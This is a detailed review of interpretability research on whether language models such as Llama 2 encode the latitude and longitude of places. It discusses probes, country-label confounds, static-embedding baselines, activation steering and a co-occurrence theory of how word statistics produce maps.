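Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places. The world list has 39,585 names, such as "Los Angeles", "Caspian Sea" and "St. Peter's Basilica", from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They kept only places whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, because a model may never have learned about more obscure ones. The American list has 29,997 names of cities, counties, ZIP codes, colleges and natural features. The New York City list has 19,838 names from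 the city's public records, including schools, churches, bridges and public housing.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" probes the hidden state of each place name's last token at every layer. A language model reads from left to right, so the last token is the first one where it can combine all the words of the name. The hidden state has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest.

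For each layer, the hidden states form a table A with one row per place, and the true coordinates form a table Y with a column for latitude and a column for longitude. The coefficients that minimise the penalised error described earlier have an exact solution:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix. The first column of Ŵ holds the probe's coefficients for latitude and the second holds those for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out one training place at a time and checking how well a probe fitted to the others predicted it. They then tested the probe on the fifth of the names held out from training.

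These are the explained variance (R²) scores on the unseen names, using a layer 60% of the way through each model:

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Linear | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | Nonlinear | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 13B | Linear | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 13B | Nonlinear | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 70B | Linear | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
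| Llama 2 70B | Nonlinear | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 neurons, could pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, but it gained at most 0.02 on the world and American lists and did worse on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models represent location linearly, or at least that a linear formula is enough to read it.

Accuracy rises smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levels off, as one would expect if the model has to combine several tokens to work out the location. For example, the last token of "Riverside County" starts with the same embedding as the last token of any other county's name, and only later layers can add information from "Riverside".

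A place's latitude and longitude can be read from the model's hidden states even when the prompt doesn't ask about location. Asking for the coordinates or hinting that the place was in New York made little difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy, as did writing the name in capitals.

### How country labels could produce a map

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the objection that their probe could learn the map from its labels. For example, suppose a hidden state contains one number per country, which is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. A probe could learn a latitude coefficient of 46 for France, 0 for Kenya and 36 for Japan. It would then put both Lille and Marseille at 46 degrees north, which is roughly right, even though the hidden states contain nothing about where France is.

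The world scores could come from hidden states that encode only each place's country, because knowing the country is enough to locate a place fairly well on a world map. The American scores require finer information, but state labels could produce them in the same way.

Leaving a country out of training is a better test of whether the hidden states encode position. If the training data includes no places in Japan, the penalty keeps the coefficient for Japan at zero, so a probe that relies only on country labels cannot place Tokyo near Seoul. If the hidden states encode position, the probe should still place Tokyo in about the right area.

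Gurnee and Tegmark scored this test by proximity error. For each place, they counted the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. A perfect probe would score 0 and a random one 0.5. They preferred this to an error in kilometres because missing by 500 km matters much more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. They left out one country, state or New York borough at a time and averaged the results:

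| List | Region left out | 7B, region in training | 7B, region left out | 70B, region in training | 70B, region left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| United States | State | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The error for a missing country is more than twice as high but still far below chance, so the hidden states must contain more than a separate, unrelated label for each country. The smallest model does barely better than chance for a missing New York borough.

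The largest model does hardly better than the smallest on countries and states left out of the training set, so its higher R² on the random split may come more from sharper detail about the regions in that set than from a better overall map.

A model could produce this result without a continuous map by storing labels for broader regions, such as the Balkans or French-speaking West Africa. A probe that had never seen Croatia would put it near Serbia and Bosnia because it shares their regional label. Barenholtz's finding that probes fail when a whole continent is left out of their training data fits this explanation, but it would also fit a map whose conversion to degrees differs between continents.

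Two further checks show that the location signal is at least broad and prominent. Leaving a whole type of place, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data raised the 70B model's proximity error on the world list only from 0.11 to 0.15, so a single formula works fairly well for both towns and landmarks. Gurnee and Tegmark also compressed the hidden states to the directions along which they varied most. With only a few of these directions, the probe could rank places quite well from south to north and west to east, but it needed many more to predict their latitude and longitude in degrees. They take this as further evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert, but regional labels would also produce a good ranking.

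### What a probe gets from the name alone

The wording of a name can itself reveal roughly where the place is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until it is compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the R² that the best predictor could reach from a restricted set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the R² that the best predictor could reach from everything the model received. The share of this gap that the probe recovers is

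U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the best possible predictor of a place's coordinates scored 0.95 and a probe scored 0.91. If a predictor using only the spelling of place names scored 0.60, the probe would recover 89% of the gap between that score and the best possible one. If the spelling-only predictor scored 0.85, the probe would recover only 60% of the gap.

Garg compared four influential probing studies, including the work on geography, with a baseline computed from the input text. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Many New York names, such as those of churches, probably exist in dozens of cities, so even a perfect model couldn't locate them all from the name. The low New York scores therefore don't measure how poorly Llama 2 stores locations in the city.

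An untrained network provides another useful baseline. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) tests a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, on Manhattan's street intersections. A linear formula read the latitude and longitude of unseen intersections from the network's features with an R² of 0.99 for both. The same formula applied to a network with random weights still reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude, so about half of the variation was predictable without any learning. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't run this control on Llama 2, so we can't tell from their scores how well an untrained model would have done.

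### Larger models give better maps

Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, a family of models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. Probes were more accurate on larger models in both families, and much more accurate on Llama 2 than on Pythia. They suspect Llama 2 did better because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the comparison to nine other model families, including GPT-2 and BERT. They used the same world list and prompted the models with "Where is X in the world?" for each place. Accuracy rose steadily with model size, and the probe recovered recognisable maps even from tiny models, so the ability doesn't seem to appear suddenly in large ones.

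Accuracy didn't depend only on model size. The largest BERT, with 336 million weights, was as accurate as a Pythia model three times its size. The multilingual model XLM-R did worse than other models of its size, even though its training text should mention a wider range of places.

Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more numbers to work with. To check whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information. Accuracy fell slightly, and they concluded that length alone didn't explain the gains. But the test was almost bound to show no gain, because a linear probe can't get anything from a second copy of a number that it couldn't get from the first. A real increase in length gives the probe new combinations of the input, so an untrained model with hidden states of the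 same length would be a fairer comparison.

Errors fell on every continent as the models grew, but their distribution across countries became more unequal.

### Neurons that track location

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The hidden state of "Los Angeles" has to support any text that might follow, and a researcher with 30,000 labelled places can fit a combination of its numbers that predicts longitude even if no later layer computes that combination. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether its output changes as expected.

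A neuron multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by its input weights, and if the result is large enough, it adds a multiple of its output weights back to the hidden state. Gurnee and Tegmark first searched for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's coefficients. The best matches responded to a place's location, whether the place was a city or a landmark. The model learned these neurons from next-token prediction, without coordinates as labels, so they can't be an artefact of the probe's training.

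The researchers then set one such neuron in Llama 2 7B to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and looked for the tokens whose loss rose most. The top ten were all in passages about climate, and seven of them were codes from the Köppen system, which classifies climates with letters. In an article about a place called Bom Jesus, the loss on "Aw", the code for a tropical savanna, rose by 2.1, so its probability fell to about an eighth of what it had been. For a second neuron, five of the top ten were the word "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

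These effects make geographic sense, since climate depends heavily on latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses spatial features, but the ablations don't support so strong a claim. They show only the most affected contexts for two space neurons, without an average effect or a comparison with other neurons. The climate neuron could also respond to tropical places without encoding latitude itself. The researchers did compare one time neuron with nine random ones, and changing its value altered the decade that the model gave for a song, film or book. They didn't run the equivalent experiment for location.

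### Moving a city to another continent

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the location in the hidden state directly. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and cities from the 100 countries with the most cities in their data. They first trained a probe f to predict a city's coordinates y from its hidden state h. Then they adjusted the hidden state itself in small steps:

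hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − ∂L(f(hₜ), y)/∂hₜ

L is the probe's error, so each step changes the hidden state in the direction that most reduces that error. The probe stays the same, but the location it predicts for the city moves closer to the true one. Reversing the sign of the step moves the prediction away from the true location, and replacing y with another city's coordinates moves it toward that city.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when they moved the earlier hidden state towards the city's true coordinates and less accurate when they moved it away. Random changes had no effect. When they moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but its answer was still Japan.

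This shows that later layers pass on changes to the location signal. But Chen and colleagues trained the classifier themselves, so we can learn little from it about the model's own predictions. They tested those predictions in a second experiment, using prompts that named a city and its district and ended in "is located in the country of". They adjusted the hidden state of the city's last token for 80 steps and had GPT-Neo predict the next word.

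Moving cities towards their true coordinates raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already using the location information about as well as it could, which left little room for accuracy to rise and a lot of room for it to fall.

The large drop has a simpler explanation. Eighty steps that increase the probe's error without limit can push a hidden state far outside the range the model normally produces, which could ruin any prediction. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with random changes of the same size for this experiment. They also didn't test whether the model would complete the sentence about Tokyo with "Argentina" after the move. If it did, that would be much better evidence that the model uses the location to predict the country.

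Places in Argentina share a country, a language and a continent as well as similar coordinates. Shifting a hidden state towards Buenos Aires probably changes all of these signals together, so even a successful shift would not show whether the model was using coordinates. Chen and colleagues conclude that an internal model of space governs the models' behaviour, but their results are equally consistent with the models using regional labels.

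Their results also differ from Gurnee and Tegmark's on linearity. Nonlinear probes consistently did better than linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo. The two studies used different models, prompts and places, so it isn't clear whether smaller models encode location less linearly or whether the probes just suited one dataset better.

### Changing the coordinates that a model states

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, came closer to testing how the model itself uses location. They asked Llama 2 questions such as "What is the latitude of Küsnacht?" and trained their probe to predict the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Training on the model's answers links the probe to the model's behaviour and rules out the true coordinates as a source of the map.

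Researchers looked for a few directions in the hidden state that varied with the model's answers. In Llama 2 13B, a small set of directions in the 5,120-number hidden state predicted the stated latitude and longitude with an R² of at least 0.79. Across the six quantities tested, two to six directions generally held almost all the information the probe could extract.

Next, they added different multiples of one direction to the hidden state of each of 100 unseen names. If the direction controls longitude, larger multiples should give steadily larger longitudes. The Spearman correlation between the multiple added and the model's answer was 0.55 for longitude, compared with 0.84 for year of birth and 0.88 for elevation. So the direction affects the model's longitude answers, but not very reliably. Longitude is a hard case because it jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific, and the method changes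 only one direction at a time.

The changes also affected unrelated answers. In Llama 2 7B, changing a direction had an average correlation of 0.65 with the quantity it was meant to control and 0.53 with unrelated quantities. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that several quantities share a general direction from small to large numbers. The model's answers about the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, may illustrate this. The unmodified model answered 40,000, and pushing along the population direction raised the answer to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. In the 13B model, the intended effects were clearly larger than the side effects, at 0.85 against 0.58.

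Some spillover into other attributes is legitimate. For instance, latitude and population are related in the real world because most people live in the northern hemisphere. But if the longitude direction partly encodes "larger number", moving along it will raise the stated longitude without moving the place on any internal map. A cleaner test would change a city's longitude and check whether the model also revises the city's time zone or neighbouring countries.

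### Place features in newer models

The experiments on newer models mostly concern facts about places or spatial words, not coordinates. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traces how four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, recall facts that link cities and countries. It uses causal tracing, which changes or restores hidden states at particular tokens and layers to find where they affect the answer. In all four models, the answer depended on the place name's tokens in the middle layers and on a later stage at which the model retrieves the answer. The pattern was similar across languages. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that information about location builds up in the name's hidden states over the first half of the layers, and it shows that later layers use what those hidden states contain. The information they use could still be a country label rather than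 a position.

*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) tests how Gemma 2 2B processes the word "near". The researchers took sentences that put each of 249 British towns a stated distance from "the city of", and replaced some of the model's internal values with values from the same sentence using "near". The replacement had the strongest effect in the early layers, on the last word of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles", and generally had more effect at longer distances. The researchers describe the results as preliminary. The replacement also doesn't line up exactly, because "near" is one token and "two hundred miles from" is several. The experiment shows how the model handles a distance in the prompt, but not whether it stores where the towns are.

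Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then examine what each feature responds to. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a variant that learns groups of related features. One group in Mistral 7B responds to cities, countries and continents, including "Chicago", "France" and "Europe". When the researchers plotted 3,552 cities with their countries and continents, cities and countries fell in separate regions of the plot. The group therefore seems to separate places by kind, but the plot doesn't show that it arranges them by position.

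*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by De Sabbata and two colleagues, studied how models process place names. In the 2026 paper, De Sabbata and colleagues say that probes and sparse autoencoders can give only preliminary evidence, so they turned to interventions.

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) presents a method for testing the shape of a model's representation, instead of assuming that latitude and longitude are the right coordinates. A researcher proposes a shape, such as a line or a circle, and computes how far apart the items would be on it. The method then searches for a linear projection of the hidden states that reproduces these distances, and scores the fit on held-out items. In models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, dates formed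 a circle, with December next to January. A smaller experiment on geography also found structures that the models shared.

Tiblias and colleagues found that disturbing the part of the hidden state that held the shape made the models worse at answering questions about time. As a control, which the next-word experiment on GPT-Neo lacked, they added the same amount of noise elsewhere, and it had almost no effect.

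## How much of the map is already present in word statistics

Probes can recover latitude and longitude from Llama 2's hidden states, but much of this information may be available without a language model. Towns near each other tend to appear in the same news stories and among the same words. Psychologists used this pattern to recover rough maps from text years before large language models existed.

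### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, studied 50 of the largest American cities using three newspapers from the mid-1990s, with 3 to 5 million words from each. They counted how often every word appeared in every paragraph and compressed this table to 300 numbers per word, a method called latent semantic analysis. Two cities get similar numbers if they appear among similar words, even if no article mentions both. Counting joint mentions wouldn't work in a sample this small, because many pairs of cities never share a paragraph. Multidimensional scaling then placed the cities in two dimensions so that cities with similar numbers were close together.

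One axis of the sheet had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.61 with true longitude, depending on the newspaper, and the other had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.44 with latitude. These maps are rough compared with those of 28 students in Memphis, whose average placements of the same cities on a blank page had correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. But the number of times a newspaper mentioned a city had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.85 with its population, compared with 0.51 for the students' estimates.

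News stories often open with a city and its state, so shared state names might have produced the map. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two cities appeared within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The counts gave correlations of 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, so newspaper format can't be the whole explanation. However, they needed about 250,000 times as much text as the newspaper analysis to reach similar correlations.

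Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the method to Middle-earth and found that how often *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* mention cities together predicts where the cities lie.

Maps built from word similarities have no fixed orientation, because a mirror image fits the similarities equally well. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) counts this as a limit of the early work, but argues that forming a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation.

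### Word2Vec against BERT and GPT-2

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, asked whether newer models hold more of this information than static word embeddings do. They took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people and put each name into short sentences such as "I come from X". They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict coordinates from the hidden states. For comparison, they trained the same probes on Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings from 2013. These are the average errors in kilometres on cities left out of training:

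| Source of the vectors | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT, large version | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

When the researchers shuffled the coordinates among the cities and trained again, the errors rose to about 7,000 to 8,000 km, so all four sources contain some geography. Word2Vec gave the best result, although the large BERT did slightly better with the linear probe. Word2Vec had the advantage of training on at least 100 billion words of news, compared with about 3 billion words for BERT. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak results to the models' small size.

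Later models did better, but size alone wasn't enough. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) prompted models for city coordinates instead of using a probe, and included three solved examples in the prompt. LLaMA 13B, from the generation before Llama 2, was off by 1,069 km on average, while OPT 13B, an earlier Meta model of the same size, was off by more than 6,000 km.

### Static embeddings on the same places

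Barenholtz tested static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's data, which they had not done themselves. He kept their list of 39,585 world places, their data split and their type of linear probe, but replaced Llama 2's hidden states with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name. For "Lake Victoria", that is the average of the vectors for "lake" and "Victoria". This average ignores word order, and no neural network processes the name.

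The R², averaged over latitude and longitude, was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, three public sets of static embeddings. Llama 2 7B scored 0.88. Looking up and averaging fixed vectors therefore gets 57% to 67% of the language model's score.

Averaging has an obvious weakness. "Victoria" is also a queen, an Australian state and a Canadian city, and its static vector mixes them all. To remove the ambiguity, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The article on the lake has its own entity vector, still fixed and still without any processing of context. These are the results for the 5,984 test places that have one:

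| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

Barenholtz's conclusion that entity vectors match Pythia is true of R², but Pythia's typical error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent lower it more than many places put a few hundred kilometres out. Pythia probably places most names fairly well and a few very badly, while the entity vectors are usually less accurate but make fewer very large errors.

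The comparison favours the entity vectors in two ways. Barenholtz matched each place to its article beforehand, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name. The entity vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place list. He presents them as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, and says they aren't a fair competitor to the language models.

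Llama 2's lead over the static embeddings arises inside its layers. Averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens before the first layer gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static embeddings. Longer vectors don't explain the lead. When Barenholtz compressed Llama 2's hidden states from 4,096 numbers to 300, the length of the static vectors, R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude.

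### Which words place a town

A word's static vector reflects the words that tend to appear near it, so Barenholtz looked for the words that indicate where a place is. For each of 15,923 common words, he measured how similar its GloVe vector was to each place's vector, and whether that similarity rose or fell with latitude or longitude.

Places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west had vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". Similarity to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

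The information is spread widely. Most of the signal remained after removing the part of the vectors associated with country names, which took out 20 of the 300 dimensions. The removal lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as the same removal for a matched set of random words.

### How far country labels go

The words that appear near a city's name are better for identifying its country than its position within that country. Porto and Faro share Portugal's language, currency and government, so the words around their names are much alike.

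On the world list, knowing only a place's country is enough to predict its coordinates well. The country-only baseline described earlier reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and Llama 2 7B scores below it. Barenholtz calls this baseline an oracle because it uses the true country label, which a real method would have to infer.

He then replaced each of Llama 2's predictions with the average of its predictions for the same country. This removes all the probe's information about positions inside countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. Averaging cancels the errors for places that the probe had put in the wrong country, and these errors had lowered R² far more than the detail inside countries had raised it.

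To measure that detail separately, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what was left. Lille is north of the average French place and Marseille is south of it, so a probe does well on this measure if its predictions are on the same sides. The country oracle scores 0. These are the correlations on the wider set of 6,690 test places with a GloVe vector:

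| Source of the vectors | Within countries, latitude | Within countries, longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Llama 2 orders places within a country better than the two static embeddings do, but not well. Barenholtz concludes that its advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country, which richer word associations would also be expected to do.

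### Position left over after removing the country

His follow-up test was more favorable to language models. He fitted a formula that predicts each number in the hidden state from the place's country, then subtracted the prediction. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the hidden states, and the probe failed almost completely, with R² falling to 0.01 or less. He then trained a new probe on the remainder.

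That probe ordered places within their countries with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama 2, and 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia, all much higher than before the removal. This is probably because the original probe minimises total squared error, almost all of which comes from differences between countries. It therefore picks coefficients that separate countries well, even if they put places within a country in the wrong order. So the original probe understates how much Llama 2 stores about positions within countries.

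Static embeddings account for only part of this finer information. When Barenholtz also removed what the static embeddings could predict beyond the country, Llama 2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

These results rule out the simplest version of the argument that a probe builds its map from country labels alone. They don't show that the map is continuous, because state and province labels would also let a probe put places on the correct side of a country. Some prompts include the label, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The correlation also pools all countries, so countries with widely scattered places, such as the United States, influence it most.

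### Leaving out a continent

A probe that read a single map of the world might be able to place a continent it had never seen, but none of Barenholtz's probes could. R² over all the held-out places was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama 2, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors.

The median errors, in degrees, show where the probes failed:

| Continent left out | GloVe, latitude | GloVe, longitude | Llama 2, latitude | Llama 2, longitude |
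|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 | 32.9 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 | 141.9 | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 | 76.9 | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 | 38.7 | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 | 168.2 | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 | 34 | 3 | 8 |

The test is hard for the Americas because leaving them out of training leaves hardly any places west of the Atlantic, and so no examples of the longitudes the probe has to predict. Always guessing the average longitude of the other four continents would give an error of roughly 140 degrees, about the same as both probes had.

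Africa is a fairer test because the other continents together cover its range of latitudes and longitudes. Llama 2's longitude error there is about half of GloVe's, but twice its own error on a random split. Its latitude error is 19.5 degrees, or about 2,200 km. Llama 2 7B is the largest model in the study, and Barenholtz says that larger ones may generalise better.

### Why word statistics contain a map

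*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why a simple linear formula can turn word statistics into degrees of latitude and longitude.

Algorithms like Word2Vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. If the words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The co-occurrence matrix M* is a table that records how far each pair departs from this:

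M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The normalized co-occurrence of two words is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts and positive if they appear together more often. A pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance predicts has a value of 1. The value is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure of association, but stays between −2 and 2. Dividing by the words' frequencies matters for geography because otherwise New York, which is mentioned often, would seem close to everywhere.

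Word embeddings can be approximated using the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues capture most of the table. If φₙ is the nth eigenvector and λₙ its eigenvalue, the nth number in the embedding of word i is approximately √|λₙ| φₙ(i).

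The theory's central assumption is that for words naming points in space or time, co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C̃(distance between i and j)

Here C̃ is a function, called a kernel, that in practice falls with distance. M*ᵢⱼ then also depends only on distance, so it is the same for any two towns 100 km apart, wherever they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both towns the same distance in the same direction leaves M*ᵢⱼ unchanged.

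For points on an evenly spaced grid without edges, the eigenvectors are provably sine and cosine waves. With kernels fitted to real text, waves that vary slowly across the whole map have the largest eigenvalues, and faster waves add finer detail.

### A worked example with five towns

Suppose towns A to E are spaced evenly along a road, at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Let M* be 1 for a town paired with itself, ½ for neighbours, ¼ for towns two steps apart and so on, halving with each step. A value of ½ means that neighbours co-occur 1.67 times as often as chance predicts. The table of M* values does not include the towns' positions.

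Subtracting the average embedding of the five towns and computing the eigenvectors gives four components. The largest three are:

| Town | True position | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −0.62 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| B | −1 | −0.48 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 0.00 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| D | 1 | 0.48 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| E | 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The first component rises steadily from one end of the road to the other, tracing half of a slow wave. The second separates the middle from the ends, and the third goes up and down more often.

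A linear probe can now recover the positions. The best formula using only the first component puts the towns at −1.73, −1.35, 0, 1.35 and 1.73, which is the right order with the ends squeezed together. Adding the third component corrects the spacing:

position = 2.79 × first component + 0.93 × third component

For town E this gives 1.73 + 0.27, or 2, and for town D it gives 1.35 − 0.35, or 1. The second component is the same for A and E, so it doesn't help.

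Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that a few slow waves are enough to recover rough coordinates, and that each faster wave makes them more precise. Their upper limit on the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/r for points on a line and 1/√r for points on a map, where r is the number of components. Halving the limit therefore takes about twice as many components on a line and four times as many on a map.

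The probe still needs labelled towns to learn which end is which and how long a step is. Reversing the sign of every number in the first column swaps A and E but gives an equally valid embedding, as with the flipped newspaper maps.

The example also suggests one reason why probes fail on missing continents. The first component flattens towards the ends of the road. A probe that used only this component and was trained only on B, C and D would learn a scale that fits the middle, then put E at 1.28 instead of 2. A linear probe can therefore be wrong outside the region where it was fitted, even when a representation made of waves contains every position.

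### How well the theory fits real places

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on the 48 contiguous American states. They built a theoretical table in which the co-occurrence of two states falls with the distance between their centres, computed its main eigenvectors and drew them as coloured maps. They drew the same kind of map for word embeddings learned from Wikipedia, for a sentence embedding model, and for the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

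The maps look alike, and broad gradients across the country come first in both. But the researchers both chose the theoretical table's two parameters and judged the match by eye. They also dropped Gemma's first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. The theory's assumptions hold only roughly for states, which are unevenly spaced and have much in common besides location.

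The evidence is stronger for time than for places. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months depends closely on the interval between them, and the embeddings of the months form a circle, as the theory predicts. When a probe read the year from the embeddings of 1900 to 2020, its error also fell with the number of components at the predicted rate. The researchers didn't run that measurement for places.

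Karkada and colleagues treated every pair of months as unrelated in the co-occurrence table, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle. This works because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order of the months. The researchers expect a map of places to survive in the same way even if no two places were ever mentioned together, because words for food, weather and local politicians vary with location.

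*Reconstructing Maps from Text* suggests the opposite. The study controlled how often city names appeared together and found that traditional models built from word statistics needed direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map, while a model that stores individual instances of text did not. This may be compatible with the earlier finding if the text in the controlled experiment had too few other words that varied with location, but nobody seems to have repeated the months experiment with cities.

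### Countries as branches of a tree

Distance can't be the only factor in word statistics, since Strasbourg shares more vocabulary with Bordeaux than with the German towns just across the Rhine. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory from maps to trees of categories. They assume that co-occurrence falls with the number of steps between two words on a tree, such as one that divides organisms into plants and animals, and animals into birds and fish.

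They prove that the first component reflects only a word's level in the tree, the next components split the largest branches, and later ones make finer splits. They found this pattern in static embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word. They tested general vocabulary, not places, but if co-occurrence drops sharply at borders, the same mathematics would give embeddings that separate continents first, then countries, then regions.

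That would fit Barenholtz's results, in which country membership dominates and finer position is only weakly present. It would also mean that the same word counts could produce both a smooth map and a set of nested regional labels, the two rival accounts of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes.

### Explained away, or explained?

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn an enormous collection of superficial statistics or a coherent representation of the real world. Barenholtz shows that decoding accuracy can't answer this question, because word statistics alone already support much of the decoding. He doesn't conclude that language models lack internal maps.

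Karkada and colleagues' theory casts doubt on the choice between word statistics and geographic knowledge. If distance governs which words occur together, the main components of the statistics form a warped map. A model that compresses those statistics has stored information about where places are, in the sense that matters for measuring stored knowledge. That information is no less real for coming from text, just as knowledge of Peru can be true when it comes from books.

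On the statistical account, passing a probe doesn't show that a model has further abilities, such as reasoning about routes or updating a town's neighbours when its position changes. Static embeddings pass the probe but can't do either of these things.

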